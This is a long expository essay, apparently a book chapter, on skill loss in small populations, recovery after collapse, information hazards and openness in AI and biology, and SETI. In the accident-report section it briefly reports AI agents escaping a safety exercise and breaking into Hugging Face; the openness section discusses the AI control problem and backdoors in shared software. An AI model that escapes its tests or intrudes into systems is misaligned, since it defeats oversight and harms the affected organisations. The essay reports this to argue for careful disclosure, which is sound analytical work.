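| 8 | 1,670 | +0.9 | −0.5 | −2.8 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.5 | −3.8 |

If a population of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, its easier skills keep improving, but more slowly, while a skill with a ratio of 8 starts to decline. People may occasionally reinvent that skill, but there are too few learners to maintain it.

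A larger $\beta$ lowers the critical number, so it helps if pupils make different mistakes. If they all misunderstand a technique in the same way, the next generation has no better version to copy.

### The Tasmanian case

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Henrich counts only one sex, because men and women did different work, and he leaves out children and the old. This gives about 800 learners for a typical skill. By his formula, 800 people can keep any skill with a ratio up to about 7.3.

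The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several sorts of net. The Tasmanians may never have had some of these, but they once had bone tools, which go back at least 18,000 years on the island. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and 15 for every one from 4,000 years ago. Soon afterwards bone tools disappear from the record. Fish bones disappear at about the same time, and early European visitors reported that Tasmanians refused fish with disgust. Stone tools, meanwhile, became slightly finer, which is consistent with the model if they were easier to make.

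Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians had good reasons to give these things up. Grease on the skin might have kept out the cold better than clothing, and seals might have been better food than fish. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar but harsher climate and kept nets, barbed spears, bows and sewn clothes. They also stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. Another archaeologist suggests that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, although this doesn't explain why seal bones continue in the record after fish bones stop.

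In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject the whole account. They argue that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Yet the Tasmanians went on weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters, mining ochre and teaching a large repertoire of songs and dances, all of which seem harder to learn. If the model were right, bone points should have been among the last things they stopped making.

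This is a serious problem for Henrich. He suggests that people may have used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, which would mean they also lost a more difficult skill, but clothing rarely survives for archaeologists to find. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answered the criticism later in 2016 in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, but they left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little depends on one example. The evidence for the loss of bone tools is good, but the evidence for a general decline is much weaker.

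The Aboriginal Tasmanians, a few thousand people with simple tools, survived some ten thousand years of isolation and changes in climate. European colonisation then killed most of them within decades, though their descendants still live in Tasmania.

Islanders elsewhere also lost skills. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described people in the Torres Islands, in the south-west Pacific, who no longer had the seagoing canoes in which their ancestors must have arrived. They had only bamboo rafts, which were too flimsy for travel beyond the island group. Such a loss can be hard to reverse, because people without canoes also lose contact with anyone who could teach them to build one.

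### Do people copy the best?

Henrich's result depends on learners copying an expert. In simulations that Vaesen and colleagues describe, a larger population brings no advantage if people copy only their parents or whatever behaviour is most common. If people copy others at random, a larger population brings an advantage only within a certain range of sizes. Several studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents.

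Henrich and colleagues reply that learning has two stages. Children first learn from their parents and later look for someone better to learn from. Aka foragers in central Africa mostly name a parent as their teacher, but boys also learn from great elephant hunters and prestigious shamans. Penan hunters in Borneo imitate macaque calls to attract pigs and deer, a method they got from another group. Researchers who only ask people to name their teachers might miss this second stage.

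In theory, a skill can survive even if only a small share of learners copy an expert, provided the population is large enough. Henrich's original paper finds that the critical number doesn't change when some learners copy their parents, but his formula implies that children who do so lose no skill. If they instead lose as much as anyone else, the population must be larger when fewer learners copy the expert. For a skill with a ratio of 7, a population of 1,232 is enough if half the learners copy the expert, because that gives the expert 616 pupils. If a tenth do, about 6,200 people are enough. If nobody does, no population is large enough.

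Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people would give up a skill just because they had become worse at it. They could practise more, or carry on fishing with nets and catch 90 fish a day instead of 100. This is plausible for nets, but some tools fail completely when one part is missing. For example, a hunter who has forgotten how to make bowstrings can't make a working bow.

### Evidence from islands and farms

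The Pacific islands offer a better test than Tasmania because they give researchers more than one case. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing tools of ten island groups around the time of early contact with Europeans. Half of them show the pattern and its exceptions:

| Island group | People | Contact with other islands | Kinds of fishing tool |
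|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | Low | 13 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | Low | 24 |
| Yap | 4,800 | High | 43 |
| Trobriand Islands | 8,000 | High | 19 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | Low | 71 |

Among ten Oceanian societies, larger populations generally had more kinds of tool. Ridley explains in *Pacific fishing technology and the catallaxy* that their tools were also more complicated, on a scale that gives a stick for prying out clams one point and a baited crap trap 16. He emphasises the contrast between Yap and Santa Cruz, which had similar populations but very different amounts of contact with other islands. The Trobriand Islands are a counterexample, since they had plenty of contact but few tools. Ten cases can't settle how much contact matters, and *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* denies that the Oceanian data support the model linking population size to tool complexity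 at all.

Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Kline and Boyd's study supported population size, and so did *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, which covered 45 farming and herding societies. The other six didn't, and four of those found that only environmental risk mattered. The two positive results also have another possible explanation, since larger societies have more full-time specialists, who get more practice.

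Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies counted the people in each group when they should have counted everyone who shared information. Hunter-gatherers on a continent learn from their neighbours, so the size of one band is a poor measure of how many people share information. The objection is reasonable, but unless someone measures contact directly, it could be used to dismiss almost any negative result. The study of farmers and herders also relied on simple population counts, but it found an effect.

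The answer may also depend on how complexity is defined. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, show that population size matters much less in such models if a complex skill is defined as one whose parts depend heavily on each other. Small copying errors then spoil the result, and having more people to copy from hardly helps.

### Experiments with groups

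Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a 2013 experiment in which the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and his colleagues put 366 male students in groups of two, four, eight or 16 to play a computer game for 15 rounds. Players saw how to draw a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, which earned more but was easier to get wrong. They could then copy or improve on each other's designs. Larger groups developed better designs, while small groups were more likely to fall back on the arrowhead and permanently forget how to make the net.

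Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Results from other experiments are also mixed. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi asked people to solve jigsaw puzzles. Performance improved from one player to the next when each could see the work of three predecessors, but not when each saw only one. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, by contrast, paper planes flew farther over time only when each person saw a single earlier plane. People who saw two or four may have been unable to keep so many designs in mind.

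These games last about an hour and involve at most a few dozen people, so they are a weak guide to what happens over centuries. They do suggest that having more people to learn from helps when learners can tell which example is best and have time to study it. Someone who glances at four unfamiliar planes may learn less than someone who takes one apart.

### Why partial contact can be better

Derex and Boyd tested the effect of contact itself in 2016. Groups of six had to find a virtual remedy for a spreading virus, either by improving an existing ingredient or by combining separate discoveries, according to Electronic Specifier's *More connectivity does not always lead to more complex technology*. Some groups worked together throughout, while others were divided into three pairs that exchanged members twice. *Collective minds* reports that the divided groups developed more advanced remedies.

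Suppose the best remedy combines two promising approaches. A fully connected group tends to copy whichever approach succeeds first and neglect the other. Three separate pairs that each pick an approach at random have a 75% chance of covering both, but someone can combine the two only if the pairs exchange members.

In computer models, the right amount of contact depends on the aim. In *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, adding links between people always raised the highest level of skill that anyone reached, but it reduced the number of different innovations, and the group's average payoff peaked at an intermediate number of links. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* also finds that proficiency rises with more links while variety falls, with a sudden jump in proficiency once people have about five links each.

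Contact protects known skills, but it can also keep people from discovering new ones. A world of well-connected researchers is very good at preserving knowledge of how to produce a standard vaccine, but it may be worse at keeping several unfashionable kinds of vaccine research going in case the standard kind fails.

### What survivors would need

A collapse would reduce both the number of people and the contact between them. If a disaster killed 99.99% of humanity, about 800,000 people would remain. That would be far more than needed to keep any skill in the first table if they formed one connected population, but isolated bands of 500 could not keep a skill with a ratio of 7 for many generations. Boats, radios and safe roads between settlements might matter as much as the number of survivors.

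Writers on recovery disagree less than they seem to, because they ask about different periods. In a 2020 study on the EA Forum, Luisa Rodriguez looked at the first decades after disasters that kill 50%, 90% or 99.99% of people. She thought the survivors were unlikely to die out even in the worst case, partly because stored food would give them time to learn to farm or fish. Haydn Belfield, in a 2023 chapter on collapse and recovery, distinguishes the danger of extinction after a collapse from the danger of failing to regain complex society. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), expects recovery even if 99% of people die.

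A catastrophe that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million, more than were alive when the first cities appeared. At 1% growth a year, they would need about 460 years to return to eight billion. Rare skills would be much more vulnerable to the same loss. If one person in 100,000 can design an electrical transformer, 80 million random survivors would include about 800 who could, but a settlement of 10,000 would have less than a 10% chance of including one. A nuclear war would make the odds worse, because it would kill city-dwellers first and many specialists live in cities.

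Karim Jebari has asked which developments would happen again if history started over. Farming and states each arose independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors would get that far again. Industry based on science arose only once, but its methods spread so quickly that nobody else had time to invent them, which weakens the evidence that it would be hard to repeat. Survivors would also know that engines and antibiotics are possible, which no eighteenth-century inventor did.

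Survivors of a collapse would inherit better materials than their ancestors had. Ruined cities would contain huge quantities of refined steel, copper and aluminium, and modern crops yield far more than wild plants. But much of what they inherited would not stay useful. Tyres perish, medicines expire, and a lathe is of little use once its owner can't replace the cutting edges.

A shortage of coal would slow recovery from a collapse but probably not prevent it. Brazil still smelts some of its iron with charcoal, and waterwheels drove factories before steam engines did. Fuel is nevertheless the usual reason for pessimism, because the first industrial countries dug coal from shallow seams, many now empty, and what remains is often too deep to mine without powered machines. MacAskill considers this a reason to leave some easily mined coal in the ground. A second collapse, after survivors had used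 up the remaining shallow coal and the best scrap, would be harder to recover from.

Skills also need institutions to support them. After Roman rule ended in Britain, people in most areas stopped using the potter's wheel for generations, even though potters across the Channel still used it. Full-time potters need customers, coins, and roads safe enough to carry pots to market. In Greece around 1200 BC, writing disappeared with the palaces, because apparently only palace clerks had used it. Greeks began writing again about four centuries later, when they adapted the Phoenician alphabet. In both cases people recovered the skill with help from abroad, which nobody would have after a worldwide collapse.

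Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that recovery doesn't have to reproduce today's institutions or technologies, as long as enough capacity remains for a viable human future. They also warn that prevention and recovery may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. A national archive that depends on the national power grid is one example.

### What a book can and cannot keep

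Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge* (2014) is a practical guide to starting again, with instructions for making soap, lime, charcoal and other basics. In Henrich's model, a good manual lowers $\alpha$, the usual loss between teacher and pupil. If it cut the ratio for a skill from 7 to 5, the critical number of learners would fall from 616 to 83. A book also stops mistakes from building up, because each generation can go back to the original instead of copying a teacher who has forgotten part of it.

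Books leave out what their authors do without thinking. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser in the early 1970s. They had professional physicists and full workshops, but none succeeded from published papers alone. All that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

The United States had a similar problem with Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. When the government needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of how to make it, and most of the experts had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product didn't work properly. They eventually discovered that the old method had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which their cleaner process removed. The original workers hadn't known this, so they couldn't have written it down.

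Thomas Thwaites, a British design student, tried to build a cheap electric toaster from raw materials in 2009. He first smelted iron by following a sixteenth-century description, but the metal shattered when he hammered it, and he succeeded only by using a microwave oven. The finished toaster cost over £1,000 and ran for a few seconds. A village that depended on such knowledge would work at it more patiently than Thwaites did, but without modern equipment like his microwave.

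The best manual would therefore be one that people had tested. Volunteers with no relevant training could try to make glass or insulin from it, and its writers could revise every page where the volunteers failed. Testing would cost less than most ways of preparing for a catastrophe. It would also show which skills can't be learned from print alone and need living practitioners to pass them on.

### Archives and refuges

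An ordinary textbook held by many libraries may be the most secure way to preserve knowledge. If 1,000 libraries hold a copy and each copy has an independent 1% chance of surviving a disaster, the chance that at least one survives is above 99.99%. A single vault would have to be extraordinarily safe to match that. The copies' chances aren't fully independent, though, because damp, fire and people desperate for fuel would threaten libraries everywhere.

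Special archives make more sense for things that libraries don't keep. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in the Norwegian Arctic, stores duplicates of crop seeds from around the world. After the war in Syria forced an agricultural research centre out of Aleppo, its scientists withdrew seeds from Svalbard in 2015, grew new plants in Lebanon and Morocco, and began to return fresh seed two years later. The vault worked as its designers intended, but restoring the collection also required trained people, working farms and international transport.

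GitHub, a website where programmers share code, stored 21 terabytes of software on reels of film in another Arctic vault in 2020. The film may last for centuries, but people would need computers to use most of the software. A paper guide to clean water would help survivors more in their first winter. A useful archive would put the simplest knowledge where people are likely to find it, and keep the rest for descendants who have rebuilt enough to read it.

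Refuges keep people as well as objects, so they can preserve skills that nobody has written down. Robin Hanson suggested in 2008 that a refuge might include hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with their tools, since most other people would have to learn their skills in very harsh conditions. Nick Beckstead (2015) doubted that purpose-built refuges would often change the outcome, because submarines, government bunkers and remote communities already protect some people. For pandemics, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2020) ranked island nations as possible refuges and put Australia, New Zealand and Iceland at the top. Whole countries have the advantage of working universities, hospitals and farms.

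Extra supplies can't make up for having too few people in a refuge. By Henrich's formula, 100 learners can maintain only skills with a ratio below about 5.2 over many generations. *Life on the edge*, a study of early hunter-gatherers on Malta, notes that small isolated groups also risk unstable populations and a loss of genetic diversity. These problems hardly matter for a stay of two or three years, because the same people who went in will come out, but a group that stays for generations will need visitors.

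## Knowledge that is dangerous to share

An archive for survivors of a catastrophe should explain how to purify water, but its editors would probably leave out instructions for a nuclear weapon, although those are just as true and were far harder to work out. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gave this kind of danger its usual name. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody to cause it. The definition excludes lies and mistakes but is otherwise very broad, and even covers a review that gives away the end of a film. Four of Bostrom's types bear on survival:

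- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a bomb or the genome of a deadly virus.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. After August 1945 every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible, which made it much easier to justify the cost of trying to build one.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out something that is already public. Anyone who wants to do great harm has a huge number of possibilities to search through, and a careful study of a country's worst weaknesses does part of the search for them.
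- A signalling hazard comes from what an act or message reveals about the sender. It may reveal an intention, for example if a government vaccinates its army against a disease that no longer circulates and its neighbours wonder why. It may also affect a reputation. Serious academics sometimes avoid a subject that attracts cranks, so important questions go unstudied.

Locking a file protects its data but does little to contain an idea that can be stated in one sentence. Attention hazards also weaken the common defence that something is "already on the internet", because few people may have noticed it there until someone points it out. Clumsy suppression can draw attention too, as when the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's rather dull memoir, in the 1980s and made it a bestseller.

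### Reasons to be open

Outsiders find mistakes that insiders miss. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom suggests that outside scrutiny may help safety more than performance. A developer soon finds out if a system can't do its job, but can believe it is safe until something goes wrong. Publication also attracts defenders, since one person may discover a flaw in widely used software that thousands are able to repair.

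Secrecy gives power to the people who keep the secrets. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, whom Bostrom quotes, observed that access to secrets brings officials status, which makes them poor judges of what must stay secret. Secrecy also helped Soviet officials hide the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths. In AI, openness makes it harder for one company to keep the benefits to itself, which was one of Elon Musk's stated reasons for helping to found OpenAI. Rivals who expect to share in the winner's success also have less reason to cut corners on safety.

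Bostrom adds that exceptions to openness may spread. If scientists are allowed to withhold dangerous results, some will find it convenient to classify embarrassing results as dangerous.

### Reasons to hold back

The same publication can reach people who want to do harm, and it can shorten a leader's head start in a race. It is also very hard to undo, whereas a laboratory that withholds a result can still publish it the next year.

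This difference can justify waiting even when release looks good on average. Suppose a release has a 90% chance of doing good worth 10 and a 10% chance of doing harm worth 50. Its expected value is

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$$

If a year of testing would show which it is but reduce the benefit by a tenth, the expected value of waiting is $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, about twice as much. The argument fails if the tests are uninformative or someone else releases the same thing in the meantime.

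Not making a dangerous discovery may be even safer than keeping it secret. Bostrom imagines a country that has a large military lead but can keep only about one generation of weapons secret. If it invents new generations faster, its rivals copy them faster, and both sides reach more destructive weapons sooner, but the lead stays the same.

### Openness in AI, soon and later

Bostrom expects nearly any increase in openness about AI to do more good than harm over the next few years, because it lets more people use existing techniques at little cost. The medium-term effects are less clear. Companies may invest less in ideas they cannot keep to themselves, but talented researchers often prefer employers who let them publish.

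He worries about two long-term problems. The control problem is how to design very advanced AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people such AI empowers to use it for the common good.

Openness could make the control problem harder because it evens out the competitors. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the leader has less time to spare. Bostrom imagines safety work that takes six months and can start only once the rest of the system is finished. Suppose, to put invented numbers on this, that leads vary at random around an average of $m$ months, with short leads more common than long ones (an exponential distribution). The chance that the leader has six months in hand is

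$$e^{-6/m}$$

With an average lead of 12 months, this is about 61%. If openness cuts the average to three months, it falls to about 14%. A small lead also discourages any safety measure that slows the system down.

Openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise advanced AI, but it also means more independent actors would have to agree on any common limit. Bostrom doubts that many competing AI systems would keep each other in check, as some people hope, partly because developers who share code may also share its flaws. He thinks the political effects of a closer race probably increase existential risk on balance.

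His conclusion depends partly on whose interests count. Nearly 1% of the world's people die each year, so anyone who cares mainly about the living has a strong reason to want the benefits of AI soon. If future generations count equally, a few years' delay hardly matters compared with a change in existential risk.

Bostrom therefore judges each form of openness separately:

| What a developer shares | Likely long-term effect | Main reason |
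|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques | Good | Everyone can build safer systems, provided the techniques don't reveal too much else |
| Goals and governance | Generally good | Rivals and the public have more grounds for trust |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may hurry |
| Algorithms and source code | Risky near the end of a race | The leader loses the time to be careful |

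A developer could share code early and stop later, since anything it publishes long before the dangerous stage would probably have spread by then. But a policy that the developer can reverse is a weak promise to share the benefits. Openness was part of OpenAI's brand when Bostrom was writing, and the company now keeps its most capable models closed.

### How to test a particular disclosure

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether a publication will help attackers or defenders more. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have found the information anyway and whether they can use it. Attackers gain most when they are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. For defenders, it also matters whether a remedy exists and how much it costs to put in place everywhere.

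A simple timeline shows how these considerations combine. Suppose a researcher discovers a weakness that attackers would find on their own after $a$ months and defenders after $b$ months, and that defenders need $d$ months to fix it once they know. The time during which attackers know of the weakness and can still exploit it is

$$\text{publish: } d \qquad \text{stay silent: } \max(0,\; b+d-a) \qquad \text{warn defenders privately: } \max(0,\; d-a)$$

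Publishing is better than silence only when $a$ is less than $b$, that is, when attackers would have made the discovery first. A private warning is at least as good as either, if it stays private. With $a = 12$ and $b = 18$, the periods of exposure are:

| Time needed for a fix | Publish | Stay silent | Warn defenders privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 8 months | None |
| 36 months | 36 months | 42 months | 24 months |
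| No fix possible | Starts at once | Starts after 12 months | Starts after 12 months |

Publicity may speed up the repair of a flaw, because owners often ignore private warnings. Computer security researchers therefore commonly tell the software maker first and publish after a deadline.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers have borrowed too much from computer security. Programmers can often repair software within weeks and send the update to every user over the internet. Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a flaw in the master-key systems of large buildings, which owners can't fix with a software update. Some viruses still have no vaccine after decades of research, so a paper that explains how to make one more dangerous may leave defenders with no useful response.

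Researchers often argue that they may as well publish because somebody else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe would have them set this argument aside and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise ten laboratories could each publish on the grounds that the other nine would. This is a good rule for a field that can agree on a policy, but it is less convincing for a lone researcher who knows that a rival's paper will appear next week. Researchers are probably too ready, though, to believe that a rival is about to publish the same work. The unilateralist's curse is also a reason to ask colleagues first.

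The framework considers only deliberate misuse. A publication that slightly helps attackers might still be worth it for the diseases it cures.

### A vaccine method

Sharing a cheaper way to make a vaccine helps defenders far more than attackers. Factories in many countries can use the method, but knowing how to protect people from a disease seldom helps much in spreading it. In 2022 the South African company Afrigen reproduced Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine on a laboratory scale without Moderna's help, relying heavily on published information.

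In 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that they had accidentally made a mouse virus that killed even vaccinated animals. Vaccine research can also show how a virus might escape immunity. It is usually sensible to publish how a vaccine is made but share any such findings only with people who need them. Limiting access is practical because these findings may be a small part of the work.

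### An accident report

If an air filter fails in a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, every laboratory with the same filter needs to know immediately. Otherwise, another laboratory might discover the fault only by having the same accident. An attacker learns little from a report of the failure, unless it describes a weakness that outsiders can exploit before anyone repairs it.

Getting anyone to write the report is harder, because the laboratory may lose its funding or licence as a result. American aviation has dealt with this since 1976 through a confidential reporting system that NASA runs. Its staff remove names before sharing the lessons, and the regulator generally doesn't penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report promptly.

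AI has nothing as well established. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss whatever companies keep to themselves. It proposes that countries agree on what counts as an incident, which incidents people must report, and who should receive which details. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, large AI developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The reports are confidential, but the law provides for anonymised public summaries.

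Different readers need different versions of dangerous information. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, other developers urgently needed to know how the agents had got out of a safety exercise. A general account was enough for the public, and a step-by-step description of the break-in could wait until engineers had fixed the vulnerabilities.

### An openly released AI model

Developers release an AI model openly when they publish its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run, study or change it. Outside researchers can look for flaws without asking permission, and users don't depend on one company. But attackers can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies.

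In 2019 OpenAI tried a compromise with its language model GPT-2, releasing progressively larger versions over nine months because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Before OpenAI had released the largest one, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. This suggests that the delay gained little time, though the students' decision to publish also shortened it. GPT-2 was very weak by today's standards, so the case is little evidence of what more capable models would let people do.

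The danger also depends on what else attackers can get. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes two biological AI models, ESM3 and Evo 2, that did worse on virus tasks because their developers had left data on certain viruses out of the training. When some of the paper's authors trained Evo 2 further on part of the missing data, it did better on such tasks. Leaving out dangerous data therefore protects an open model from misuse only as long as the data are hard to find elsewhere.

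Of the three cases, the open model is where the decision to publish depends most on capability. Publishing a model is usually worthwhile if it adds little to what attackers can already do. If a model could help them cause a pandemic, it would be much easier to get the research benefits by letting vetted outsiders test it on the developer's computers.

### What rivals could safely work on together

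Governments face a similar choice when they consider joint research with a rival. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets.

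Bucknall and colleagues ask where cooperation on technical AI safety might be similarly safe. They consider four risks:

- The research might make AI in general more capable. Training with human feedback, for example, improved both the behaviour of language models and their usefulness.
- It might help the rival catch up.
- It might expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
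- It might give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then rate four areas of work:

| Area | More capable AI | Help to a rival | Exposed secrets | Chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
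| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

They conclude that protocols and verification are easier areas for cooperation than evaluations and infrastructure, though they don't advise against the other two.

Protocols score well because they mostly record what all the parties already know, though governments may still try to write standards that favour their own companies. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. It need not reveal how to build a better model, but inspectors might notice a data centre's security arrangements, and a rival that helped to design the checks might build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find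 flaws in them.

Evaluations are harder to share safely because testers try to get the best possible performance from a model, and the methods they use can make models more capable. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some models. Tests for help with biological or cyber attacks also require expert knowledge that governments don't want to share. Partners could use shared computers for almost anything, including building dangerous systems, although other partners would be more likely to notice.

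These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they cover risks but not benefits. The safest area may also be the least useful, since nobody learns anything new from a protocol that records common knowledge. Verification looks more valuable, because agreements to slow a race need a way to confirm that each side complies. The exchange of testing practices that the US Treasury Secretary expected with China in November 2026 would be fairly safe if it dealt with the general reliability of tests, but much riskier if it included the tests for biological weapons.

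### Limited access to biological data

Biologists have long published most of their data, and Bloomfield and colleagues want this to continue. They propose five "Biosecurity Data Levels" for information about pathogens. The lowest level would contain the vast majority of biological data and have no restrictions. Each higher level would have stricter controls, based on how much the data might help an AI system design a more dangerous pathogen. The proposal focuses on new data, since nobody can reliably withdraw what is already public.

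One recommendation for the most sensitive data is to use trusted research environments. Researchers send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY in England already works this way with health records. Training a large AI model in such a system would be harder because it would need far more computing power.

The proposal assumes that results from experiments on how viruses behave are more dangerous than genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already make useful predictions from sequences. If that continues, the levels will need to be revised, perhaps to restrict much more data. Jaime Yassif of NTI, a non-profit security organisation, also considers it unresolved how broad the controls must be, but thinks access should be tiered rather than all or nothing.

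NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies the same principle to software. It recommends controls that match each tool's risk, and free or cheap computing for developers who adopt the controls. It also recommends fair access, which matters because a scientist at a small university in a poor country may find it hardest to prove that she is trustworthy.

More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on data to keep AI from helping people to make biological weapons. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, took up their appeal in the journal *Science*. A blog post from the University of Virginia then asked the obvious question in its title, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026)

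Restrictions on sharing pathogen data might have slowed the response to COVID-19, depending on who could lift them. Bloomfield and colleagues would remove the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But the WHO did not declare COVID-19 an international emergency until 30 January 2020, 19 days after Zhang's team published the genome and more than two weeks after Moderna had designed its vaccine. An exemption that depended on such a declaration would have come too late. Health authorities would need the power to lift the restrictions as soon as they saw an unexplained cluster of cases.

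Registration alone need not cause much delay. GISAID, a database that laboratories used to share millions of coronavirus genomes, already requires users to identify themselves and accept its conditions. A similar record of who has used which data could also help settle the dispute over the Pandemic Agreement's annex, though scientists who want to stay anonymous would object.

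## What other civilisations could teach us

All human knowledge comes from one civilisation, which is too young to know whether it will survive its own technology. An older civilisation on another planet might know whether such survival is possible. In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1978), the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that a single radio message from space would show "that it is possible to live through technological adolescence", because the senders must have done so.

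Sagan expected the senders to be far ahead of us. A society only slightly behind ours would have no radio telescopes, and humans have had radio for little more than a century. Most stars in the galaxy are also much older than the Sun, as *When SETI Succeeds* points out, so any civilisations around them probably had a long head start. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.)

### What one message would prove

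A message would show only that its senders had lived long enough to send it. Sagan guessed that the galaxy contains about a million technical civilisations, which would put the nearest about 300 light-years away. Its message would be some 300 years old on arrival, and the senders might have died out by then.

One survivor also says little about how many others failed. As an illustration, suppose that every survival rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. If astronomers already knew of one civilisation that had reached our stage, and then learned that it had survived, the average would rise to 67%. But a radio search finds only civilisations that lived long enough to transmit. If $n$ civilisations have reached our stage, and all we learn is that at least one survived, the average becomes

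$$\frac{n+3}{2(n+2)}$$

With ten civilisations this is 54%, and with a million it is barely above 50%.

Sagan claimed only that survival is possible, and a message would matter most to people who doubt it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that no civilisation ever survives, and otherwise considers all survival rates equally likely. Their expected survival rate is 25%, and it would rise to 54% if they learned that at least one of ten civilisations had survived.

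### Advice from strangers

Sagan hoped that an early message might contain detailed instructions for avoiding technological disaster. In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) include such instructions in the best case, along with help against hunger, poverty and disease. They think physics and chemistry would be the easiest subjects to discuss, since the same laws presumably hold everywhere, but they are less confident that alien knowledge would help with social problems on Earth.

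Much of the advice humanity needs is social, and another civilisation's social advice might not suit humans, which seriously limits what we could learn from it. A species whose members are all close relatives, like ants in a nest, might have kept the peace without courts or inspectors. Social advice would also be harder to test than physics. Human physicists could test an alien equation in a laboratory, but people would have to live under an alien constitution for a long time to find out whether it worked.

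A simple warning might be more useful. Cooperation alone can't prevent a disaster caused by a hidden danger of Bostrom's Type 0, but one sentence from a civilisation that had seen such a disaster might protect people from it. The same sentence could also be an information hazard.

People would also have to learn without a teacher. If they sent a question to a civilisation 300 light-years away, the answer would take 600 years to arrive, and Sagan expected that decoding a message could take decades. The laser builders of the 1970s could not build their lasers from published papers alone, even though fellow physicists had written them.

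Baum and colleagues also describe many ways in which contact could do harm:

| Kind of contact | What people might gain | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection only | Proof that humanity is not alone | Conflict over what the discovery means and who should reply |
| A message | Science, and advice on avoiding catastrophe | Harmful software, plans for a dangerous device, loss of faith in human culture |
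| Physical contact | Help with hunger and disease | Attack, new diseases, invasive species, machines out of their makers' control |

They give no probabilities and warn that a long list of harmful scenarios doesn't make harm likely. Some traditional fears, such as being enslaved or eaten, seem weak. Visitors able to cross interstellar space would probably have machines to work for them and better ways to make food, and human flesh might not even be digestible. But a civilisation so far ahead could easily destroy us if it had another reason. Even an entirely unselfish one might decide that a fast-growing species was a threat to everyone else.

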